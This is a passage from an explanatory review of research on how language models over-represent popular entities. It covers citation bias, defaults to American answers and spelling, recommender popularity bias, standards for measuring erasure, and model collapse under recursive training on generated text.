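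In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025), Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 166 machine learning papers that appeared online after the model's training data ended. They gave it each paper's authors, abstract and introduction, with numbers in place of the citations, and asked it to suggest references. Over five runs, 64% of the suggestions matched a paper in the Semantic Scholar database. These matches had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the original references did. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

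A larger study, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025), covered all fields of research. It gave GPT-4o the title, abstract and publication details of each of 10,000 journal papers and asked for as many references as the paper had. About 43% of the 274,497 suggestions matched a real work. Of those matches, about 90% were among the most-cited 10% of their field and year, and over 60% were among the top 1%, more than twice the rate for the papers' own references.

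The model's suggestions were about as close in subject to each paper as its own references were, so the model was not just listing the same famous works for every paper. Mobini, Holst and colleagues, in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, also found that the suggested works cite one another in much the same patterns as the works people chose.

### Citations written for the same purpose

Authors cite some papers for support and others to disagree with them, and the two kinds differ in how well known they are. Liu, Chen and colleagues took this into account in *Citing Less Critically* (September 2026). They removed 63,944 sentences containing citations from 1,746 language-processing papers published in 2025, then asked six models to write each missing sentence and name as many papers as the original did. They gave the models the sentences before and after the gap, the section heading,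 and the paper's title, venue and year. Another model then classified every sentence, human or generated, as supporting, contrasting with or merely mentioning the cited work.

The gap was widest for supporting citations, where the papers models chose were cited 1.3 to 4.5 times as often as those people chose. The ratio was 4.45 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 3.59 for GPT-5.1 and 3.58 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The gap was much smaller for contrasting citations, and two models chose less cited papers than people did, with ratios of 0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.78 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A general preference for highly cited papers would not by itself produce this difference between supporting and contrasting citations. Liu and colleagues suggest that training text may mention highly cited papers more often in a positive context.

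The comparison matches citations by purpose within each paper rather than gap by gap, so if a model replaced a criticism with praise, its citation counted as supporting. This happened often, as only 35% to 51% of the contrasting sentences stayed contrasting in the models' versions.

Part of the gap may arise because people cite their own and their collaborators' papers, which makes human citations less famous and which a model has little reason to do. Among the citations that Liu and colleagues could place in a network of co-authors, such papers made up 7% to 10% of human choices and at most 1.6% of any model's. If these papers typically have a tenth as many citations as the others, leaving them out would bring a ratio of 3.6 down to about 3. The models also cited older papers, which have had more time to collect citations, and Liu and colleagues didn't adjust the citation counts for age.

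Decoding may have contributed too, because all six models ran at a temperature of 0.

### An audit of ten models

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, March 2026) examines the papers that ten mostly small or mid-sized models listed on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Naser checked 69,557 references against three databases and confirmed 40,529. The median citation count of the confirmed references ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,132 for GPT-5-nano. Naser puts the median for papers in these fields at 50 to 100, without giving a source.

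This gap is weak evidence of amplification. The prompts asked for "the most important and influential papers" or "the most significant recent advances", and a librarian given the same request would also name highly cited work.

The median paper is also the wrong baseline for a list of references. Suppose a field has three papers, with 10, 10 and 980 citations. The median paper has 10 citations, but 98% of all references point to the paper with 980. A model that cited exactly as people do would therefore mostly cite a paper far above the field's median. In the masked-sentence study, the papers that people cited had between 322 and 670 citations on average, depending on the purpose.

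The medians may also depend partly on papers that Naser supplied, because some prompts made the models choose from a given list. The failure rates for the two kinds of open request were 74.1% and 55.0%, both well above the overall rate of 41.7%, so the overall rate probably includes choices from those lists. The audit compares models with the published literature, so it doesn't show whether they cite famous papers more than people or their training text do.

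### References that drop out of the count

An invented paper has no citation count, so all these studies compare only the suggestions that match a real work. This could create an apparent preference for famous papers, because models describe obscure papers less accurately, which makes them harder to match. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 produce 100 references in computer science and checked each by hand. Among the references that matched a real paper, the accuracy of the details correlated with the logarithm of the citation count at 0.75. Accuracy began to rise markedly at around 90 citations, and above about 1,200 the model reproduced most references almost word for word.

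Suppose half the papers a model would cite have 50 citations and half have 1,000, as in human reference lists. If the model describes 20% of the less-cited papers and 80% of the highly cited ones accurately enough for a database to find them, the highly cited papers make up 80% of the confirmed references. The confirmed references are then about 2.5 times as highly cited as the human ones, on the logarithmic average that Liu and colleagues use, even though the model has no preference for highly cited papers.

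Many generated references drop out of the analysis because they can't be confirmed. In the masked-sentence study, the database contained 86.7% of the human references, but 39.5% of those from Claude 3.5 Haiku and 81.9% of those from DeepSeek-V3.2. Naser found that 16.5% of the titles produced by only one model matched a real paper, compared with 95.6% of those produced by three or more models. Counting only confirmed references therefore removes most of the rarest titles in the output.

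Some of the references excluded because they could not be matched are not invented. Naser could not confirm 56.8% of the references from Claude Haiku 4.5 under a strict matching rule, but a looser rule reduced this to 22.8%. Liu and colleagues checked a sample of 100 unmatched titles from GPT-5.1 and found that 51 were garbled versions of real titles, 28 were invented, and 21 were correct titles that the matching had missed.

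To correct for dropout, the study of 166 papers left out the human references whose generated counterparts did not exist. These references were the least cited, but leaving them out reduced the gap in medians only from 1,326 to 1,257 citations. Liu and colleagues instead repeated their analysis on the 12,556 sentences for which the human original and all six models had at least one matched reference. The ratios for supporting citations stayed at 3.7 to 4.7 in the four models with the widest gaps. These checks make the passages comparable, but they don't restore the obscure papers that a model failed to describe correctly.

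In a stricter test, the study of 10,000 papers by Algaba and colleagues compares the GPT-4o suggestions that exist for each paper with an equal number of the most-cited works in the paper's own reference list. If GPT-4o had started with works as highly cited as those in the list and only the most obscure had dropped out, the two groups would have about the same number of citations. GPT-4o's suggestions were still more highly cited, so dropout alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

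Differences between models also suggest that dropout is not the main cause. If it were, the models that lose the most references should have the most famous ones left. But DeepSeek-V3.2 lost the fewest references in the masked-sentence study and had the highest ratio. In the audit, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had the lowest failure rates and the highest median citation counts. This is weaker evidence than the top-k test, because a model that mostly cites famous papers will also make fewer mistakes.

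These assistants favour already common papers more than people do. This supports the amplification view and differs from the result for story names, where the favourites had been rare. However, the assistants may be reproducing the frequencies in their training text, where famous papers could be even more prominent than in reference lists. None of the four assistant studies counted mentions of papers in that text.

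### The default to the United States

Questions such as "What is the national emergency phone number?" have different answers in different countries. In April 2026, *Location Not Found* introduced LocQA, a set of 44 such questions in 12 languages, with correct answers for 49 language-country pairs. It tested 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on these questions without naming a country.

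For each language other than English, the study measures the default to the United States as

B = O − E

Here O is the fraction of questions for which the response includes the American answer. E is the fraction of the language's countries for which that answer is correct, averaged over the questions. Subtracting E allows for coincidences, such as another country having the same drinking age as the United States.

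Suppose four countries share a language and the test has two questions. One country shares the United States' answer to the first question and none shares its answer to the second, so E is (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125. A model that includes the American answer in one of its two responses scores 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375.

The average score was 0.24, and individual models ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. Responses included the American answer 50% of the time, compared with the 26% that E predicts. The American default was strongest for questions about the state and public life.

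| Topic | American answer in responses (O) | Expected (E) | Default to the United States (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and country | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Language | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Holidays and calendar | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Leisure and culture | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Law | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

Law and leisure have only three questions each, so their low scores may not hold for other questions on those topics.

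The score treats a response that lists several countries' answers, including the American one, the same as a response that gives only the American answer. Longer lists raise O but not E, so a model can score highly just by listing more answers. In Spanish, for example, the United States is one of the 20 countries in the test, so a complete list would always contain the American answer. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and needlessly added the American one. In 6.5%, it replaced the local answer with the American one, and in another 8.7% it preferred the option that happened to match the American answer.

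In the study, post-trained models defaulted to the United States more often than their base versions in every model family tested, but they also listed more answers per question. The two increases had a correlation of 0.95. Post-training may therefore have taught the models to list more options, often including an American one, without making them more likely to choose the American answer when they give only one.

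The other countries a model favours depend on the language of the question. In Spanish, models gave the answers for Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States too often, and those for Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador too rarely. In French, they over-represented France and under-represented Haiti, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Mali. In English, they over-represented the United States and under-represented South Africa, New Zealand and Australia. Post-training tended to reduce these differences between countries that share a language, but it also made models default to the United States more often.

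Models still sometimes default to the American answer when the prompt names another country. Among models that answered more than 70% of these prompts correctly, the more accurate ones tended to give the American answer in a larger share of their errors.

LocQA's baseline is an even split among the countries that share a language, so Uruguay counts as much as Mexico, whatever their populations or shares of Spanish text. The results show that models give American answers to people who are probably asking about somewhere else. But they don't show whether models amplify a frequency gap in their training text or only reproduce it, because Spanish or Hindi training text may itself mention American rules and institutions more often than those of many smaller countries.

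### American English in training text and output

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) come closer to a comparison with training text in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, a study of spelling and vocabulary. They built a classifier that labels a text as American or British English by looking up its short phrases in American and British books. It correctly labeled 93% of 1,500 news passages.

The classifier labelled 72% to 80% of the documents in six public training collections as American. The researchers then asked ten models to answer questions in English, without specifying a variety, and the classifier labelled 66% to 79% of the answers as American, depending on the model and the type of question. The ranges are similar, so the models appear to reproduce the imbalance. If a model sharpened a 75% share as much as a temperature of 0.7 would, about 83% of its answers would be American, which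 is more than any of the ten models produced.

The six collections are not the exact training text of the ten models, and a variety of English is not an entity. Post-training may also add to the preference for American forms. Nayeem and Rafiei compared a base model with its post-trained version in five model families, and in all five, replacing an American form with its British equivalent raised the prediction error more after post-training. Even so, the comparison between the collections and the models shows that a strong preference for the common option can match the training text closely.

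Instructions changed the shares much more in some models than in others. Asking for British English lowered GPT-4o's American share from 79% to 45% on one set of questions, but lowered StableLM 2's only from 74% to 70%.

### Films and other recommendations

A recommender system chooses products, such as films, based on data about a user's tastes. Conventional systems learn mostly from many users' ratings or purchases. They have little data about films that few people have rated, so they tend to recommend popular ones. A language model may also have learned about an obscure film from reviews or plot summaries, although its training text probably contains more about popular films.

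Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, compared a simple recommender based on a language model with conventional systems on a film recommendation task. The language model was less biased towards popular films by their own measure, even without any step to counteract the bias.

This finding is compatible with amplification because it compares language models with conventional recommendation systems. For example, popular films might make up 80% of what people watch, 95% of a conventional system's recommendations and 88% of a language model's. The language model would then have less popularity bias than the conventional system but would still favour popular films more than viewers do. Comparing its recommendations with training text would require counting how often the text mentions each film.

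Ishihara's news recommender, which used greedy decoding, seemed to show the opposite. But its recommendations were compared with what readers opened next, not with another system's recommendations, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Some recommenders only let the model choose from a supplied list, so it cannot invent items and its choices can be compared with the list. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) tested this with references for 660 papers, replacing the authors' names with invented male or female ones. Each reference appeared under both kinds of name, so differences in quality could not explain the choices. When half the names were male, none of the four models had a significant preference. When most were male and the list had at least 30 references, three of the four models chose male names more often than their share of the list. When most were female, the models generally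 chose female names about in proportion to their share.

If the model simply preferred whatever was common in the list, it would have favoured women in the last case too. The experiment concerns groups of authors rather than individual entities, but it shows that a model can amplify an imbalance in one direction and only reproduce an equal imbalance in the other.

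## Which distribution a model ought to match, and who is harmed when it does not

In He's experiment, the list of references provided the standard, because anyone could count the male names in it. Most requests come without such a list. Suppose users often ask a model to name a country for a story, and it names France twice as often as Brazil. Whether it names France too often depends on the reference distribution.

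| Standard | Mentions of France per mention of Brazil | Verdict on a ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2's training text | about 3 | Too little France |
| Recent news | probably above 1 | Unclear |
| Equal shares | 1 | Twice as much France as there should be |
| World population | about 1/3 | Six times as much |
| The user's request | depends on the story | Depends on the story |

The news entry is a guess from the country study's collections, in which France ranked third and Brazil was outside the top ten.

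### The case for each standard

If the standard is to match the training text, nobody has to decide how much attention a country deserves. A test of amplification also needs this standard. But it reflects every earlier decision about which pages to collect and repeat, and it gives little space to people who publish little.

News is more current than training text, which is out of date by the time a model is in use. That makes news a sensible standard for a model that writes about world affairs. But news coverage follows wars and disasters, so it is a poor guide to where fiction should take place.

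A population standard counts every person equally. Schwöbel and colleagues give populous countries more weight in their measure because under-predicting them affects more users. Population suits their prompt "I live in" better than it suits most prompts, because randomly chosen people who completed it truthfully would name each country in proportion to its population. It suits stories less well, because Luxembourg would be the setting of about one story in 12,000.

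Giving every country an equal share treats countries, rather than people, as having a claim to attention. This is a good rule for a test set, which needs enough examples from every country to show where a system fails. According to Schwöbel and colleagues, an earlier measure of erasure by gender and race also assumed equal shares. For countries, the result depends on what the list counts as a country, since listing England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland separately would give the United Kingdom four shares instead of one.

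For everyday use, the best standard is usually what the request calls for. Someone in Lima who asks for the emergency number wants Peru's, regardless of how common Peru is in the training text or the world. But the model has to infer where the user is, and a request for a story with no other details gives it almost nothing to infer from. It then needs a default, which has to be based on one of the other standards.

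When a question has a best answer, a model should give that answer every time. It should always name the same country when asked which has the most people, even if a tenth of human writers get it wrong, and the same paper when asked which one introduced a particular method. It is harder to decide how much a model's recommendations should vary. One statistics textbook may be the best choice for most beginners, so recommending it to all of them could serve nearly every user well. But it would also leave other good books unread, and if the model has misjudged the book, everyone gets the same bad advice. No country is the best setting for a story, so accuracy can't justify choosing France every time.

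### What a claim of erasure has to specify

An uneven distribution is not in itself a harm. In a 2026 paper that defines erasure harms, Liu and colleagues list six things a claim of erasure has to specify. The table applies them to a model that writes 1,000 stories without instructions about the setting.

| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what may be missing | Uganda and its people |
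| Object of analysis | Where to look | The settings of the 1,000 stories |
| Background conditions | The unjust pattern that the output should not continue | English-language publishing has long neglected African settings |
| Base knowledge | What the output should draw on | Writing about any place where a story could happen |
| Alternative | A better output, which continues the pattern less | About five stories take place in Uganda |
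| De-emphasis | How the output falls short of the alternative | No story takes place in Uganda |

Uganda would get five or six stories in 1,000 whether stories were divided by population or equally among countries. A model with that share would leave Uganda out of all 1,000 by chance less than 1% of the time. For India or Luxembourg, the expected share would depend heavily on which standard was used, and anyone claiming that a model's share was wrong would have to defend that choice.

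Liu and colleagues reviewed nine papers on erasure in language technology and found that few explicitly state the alternative to erasure. They ask why Schwöbel and colleagues compare models with the number of English speakers in each country rather than with the countries where the models' users live. They also find it unclear whether that study measures the erasure of countries or of the English speakers in them. Valuing Pakistani speakers of English less than Canadian ones wrongs them in a different way than forgetting that Pakistan exists.

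Most of the papers look for a pattern across many outputs, but Liu and colleagues point out that a single output is sometimes enough. If a news article reports that police officers shot and killed a man, and a model's summary says he died in an "officer-involved shooting", a reader can compare the two and see that the summary obscures who shot him. A single story set in France can't be checked this way, because the request didn't call for another country, such as Uganda.

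### Requiring output to be proportional

Peale, Raman and Reingold (2025), in *Representative Language Generation*, turn the first standard, the training data, into an exact rule and ask when a program can obey it. In their setting, a generator sees a stream of valid items from an unknown collection, such as pictures of animals. It must eventually produce only valid items that it has not seen before. A generator could satisfy this with new pictures of cats for ever, even if only a third of the examples were cats. The added rule is that at every step, for every group A,

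|P(output is in A) − share of A among the distinct examples so far| ≤ α

where α is a tolerance. Repeating the examples would satisfy this rule easily. The difficulty is that the output has to be new and valid as well as proportional.

Peale and colleagues prove that this is possible with finitely many candidate collections and finitely many non-overlapping groups. The generator then succeeds after a number of examples known in advance. If the candidates form an infinite list, it still succeeds, but the number of examples it needs depends on which candidate is true.

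Even two groups can make the task much harder. For example, the candidate collections might all contain zero and every negative whole number but differ in which positive numbers they contain. Without the rule, a generator can always produce another negative number. Under the rule, a generator given only positive examples has to produce positive numbers, and there may be no fixed number of examples that is enough to determine which ones are valid.

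With infinitely many groups, the rule can be impossible to obey. Suppose the groups contain 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on items, the examples arrive one group at a time, and α is 0.5. After 14 examples, the group of eight makes up 57% of the examples so far, so it should receive at least 7% of the output. But all eight items have already appeared, so none of them would be new. The same thing happens at the end of every later group. The rule also makes computation harder. If a generator can get information about collections and groups only by checking whether particular items belong to them, no finite number of checks per step is always enough to obey the proportionality rule, though a finite number can be enough without it.

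These obstacles matter little for countries, because there are few countries and there is always another sentence to write about each. The tolerance, α, matters more. Because it is the same for every group, a generator can ignore groups whose share is smaller than α, as Peale and colleagues acknowledge. If mentions of 200 countries follow Zipf's law and α is one percentage point, a generator could omit the 168 rarest countries by giving each of the other 32 at most one point more than its correct share. A limit on the share ratio would protect rare countries better, but checking it would take far larger samples.

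A developer who prefers another standard, such as population shares, could apply the same rule by assembling data with those shares and requiring the output to match. The mathematics doesn't help with choosing the standard.

### Which harms researchers have measured

Claims about harm usually combine a measurement of the output with an assumption about its effects. For local users, the measurement is solid. Models often give American answers to people who are probably asking about somewhere else, and Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models' descriptions of countries in the Global South contained less about culture than their descriptions of countries in the Global North. These studies examined outputs and did not follow users, so any claim about how often such answers mislead people, rather than just annoy them, is an inference. Liu and colleagues leave effects after deployment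 to future work.

Synthetic datasets are easier to study because a mismatch with the intended setting is visible in the data. One study that Liu and colleagues discuss compared more than a thousand generated descriptions of people with material from 141 survey participants, and concluded that such descriptions can erase identities. The participants reflected the population of the United States, so the comparison can't show how well a model would describe people in Peru. A product built on such data could plausibly work worse for Peruvians, but testing that would require trying the product there.

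Assistants suggest highly cited papers more often than authors choose them, but how much this harms obscure papers also depends on how many of the suggestions authors accept. Suppose highly cited papers receive 30% of the citations that authors choose and 60% of those that assistants choose. If authors left a tenth of their citations to assistants, their overall share would rise from 30% to 33%. The effect could be larger if authors also read less widely.

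### When models rewrite the news

More generated text does not necessarily make a body of writing less varied. In *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, Johansen and Baumann (2025) simulated Danish news outlets using language models to rewrite each other's articles. They sorted 104,761 articles from 2022 into 9,267 topics and replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the articles in a topic with rewrites of others. They then measured how similar the articles on each topic were in meaning.

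When models rewrote one article at a time, coverage became more diverse for all three models tested. Much of the original coverage was nearly identical because outlets had reprinted copy from the news agency Ritzau, so even a mediocre rewrite added variety. When Johansen and Baumann removed the articles that relied on agency copy, the remaining originals were more varied, and rewriting them one at a time made coverage less diverse.

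Part of the increase in diversity came from the main prompt, which told the models to make their articles different. Removing that instruction cut the increase by 45% to 64%. The increase persisted through three rounds of rewriting, although it shrank somewhat after the first round when models replaced half the articles each time.

The rewrites also lost information. Given the same agency article, DeepSeek-V3.2 left out 25.4% of the named entities, while the journalist left out 11.8%. The versions of the simulation that most increased diversity also tended to omit the most entities and numbers. More varied meaning therefore doesn't imply that a wider range of people and places appears in the news.

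The study doesn't report whether the omitted entities were mostly rare ones. But even if names were omitted at random, rare entities would be more likely to disappear from the coverage entirely. If each rewrite independently drops a quarter of the names, a village that appears in one article has a 25% chance of disappearing, compared with about 0.1% for a city that appears in five.

### Training on generated text

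Generated text ends up on the web, where developers collect training text for later models. Schwöbel and colleagues warn that this could create a "vicious circle", in which countries that models underrepresent become even rarer in the training text for the next models. They do not measure this risk.

Even a model that doesn't favour common entities can omit a rare one from its generated text by chance. An entity with a share of 1 in 10,000 is absent from a synthetic text of 10,000 mentions with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 0.37. If a second model is trained only on a text that omits the entity, its training data contains no evidence that the entity exists. The second model might still produce the name by combining the right tokens, but it can't recover the entity's proper share.

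Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how fast such losses build up when each model exactly matches the shares in its training text and is trained only on the previous model's output. If an item occurs λ times in the original text, the probability that it survives k rounds is at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). The number of rounds an item lasts therefore grows roughly in proportion to its original count. The table gives the probability of loss from a more exact version of their formula, assuming every text is as long as the original.

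| Mentions in the original text | Lost after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | almost never | almost never | 14% |

Under this process alone, even Luxembourg, with 6.8 million mentions in OLMo 2's training text, would be safe for millions of rounds. The entities at risk are villages, minor papers and people with only a few mentions.

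Decoding can greatly speed up the loss, because each model would sharpen shares that the previous one had already sharpened. If each model learned its predecessor's text perfectly and wrote at a temperature of 0.7, the 8 to 1 ratio in the five-country example would grow to 19.5 to 1, then to about 70 to 1, and then to 430 to 1.

### The dispute over model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made this worry widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They use "model collapse" for a process in which models trained on earlier models' output first lose the tails of the original distribution and eventually produce text with little resemblance to it. Their proof for discrete distributions extends the sampling argument above to the point where only one item is left.

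Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for the whole training set, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated this for nine generations. Later models increasingly wrote text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

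This experiment probably overstates how much plain sampling would narrow the text, because the models used beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial continuations at each step and so favours likely text. The researchers note that unlikely events often matter to marginalised groups, but they did not count mentions of any group.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied to an earlier version of this work, objecting that nobody deletes the existing web whenever a new model appears. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. In each round, they either replaced the stories with generated ones or added the generated ones to everything collected so far. With replacement, the error on held-out stories kept rising, and it rose faster when the models wrote at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. With accumulation,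 the error stayed level or fell.

They also proved that, in a simple linear model, accumulation keeps the total error bounded. Round i adds an amount of error proportional to 1/i², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit.

This answers the prediction that models will become useless, but not the worry about rare entities, because average error barely changes when a model under-produces them. If a model halves the probability of a name with a share of 1 in 10,000, its average error per mention rises by only 0.00007. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw a similar loss in a test with pictures of faces, where the generated faces became less diverse even with accumulation. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to have disappeared.

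Accumulation keeps a rare entity in the training text, but its share can still shrink. Suppose each round adds as much generated text as there was original text, and no model ever mentions a certain village. After nine rounds, the village's share of the training text is a tenth of what it was originally.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, which explains part of the disagreement. The same experiment can count as collapse if the term means any rise in error, but not if it means error that grows without limit. They expect no catastrophic rise in average error as long as human text accumulates along with generated text. But they expect models to lose some of the tail of the real distribution, and consider it unclear how much and how fast. This is a notable concession because Schaeffer also worked on the 2024 reply.

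By 2026, researchers mostly agreed about the extreme cases. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and describes accumulating real data as a way to mitigate it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds that the outcome depends on the quality of the first model and on how the amount of training data changes.

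How much of the tail survives in a mixture is still an open question. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) provides some of the most useful figures so far. It repeats the fine-tuning of OPT-125m on Wikipedia text for ten rounds, with different amounts of fresh human text in each. Perplexity on human text started at 47.

| Fresh human text | Perplexity after ten rounds | Rare words left |
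|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 59% |
| 10% | 68 | 69% |
| 30% | 56 | 81% |
| 50% | 52 | 89% |

Fresh text protected average performance much better than rare words. With 10% fresh text, the models avoided about 60% of the rise in perplexity but only a quarter of the loss of rare words. Even when half the text was fresh, a tenth of the rare words disappeared. These results are for words rather than entities, and a small model fine-tuned on a small collection will lose rare words faster than a large model trained on trillions of tokens, but the change is in the direction the sampling argument predicts.

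Filtering generated text for quality may not help. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that selection can speed up the loss when the filter compares new text with a narrow local sample. For instance, a hospital that keeps only synthetic records resembling those of its own patients would throw out records of conditions that are rare there but common elsewhere.

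The dispute has mostly concerned pretraining, where human text accumulates. Post-training can be closer to the replacement case, since developers sometimes fine-tune a model entirely on other models' answers, as with the Think version of Olmo 3. The model has already learned from human text, which should slow the loss of rare entities, but the new examples may not include any of those entities.

Counting mentions may also miss part of the damage. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained an image model on a mixture of real pictures and its own output. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Similarly, Uganda could keep its share of mentions while the text about it lost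 most of what is specific to Uganda.
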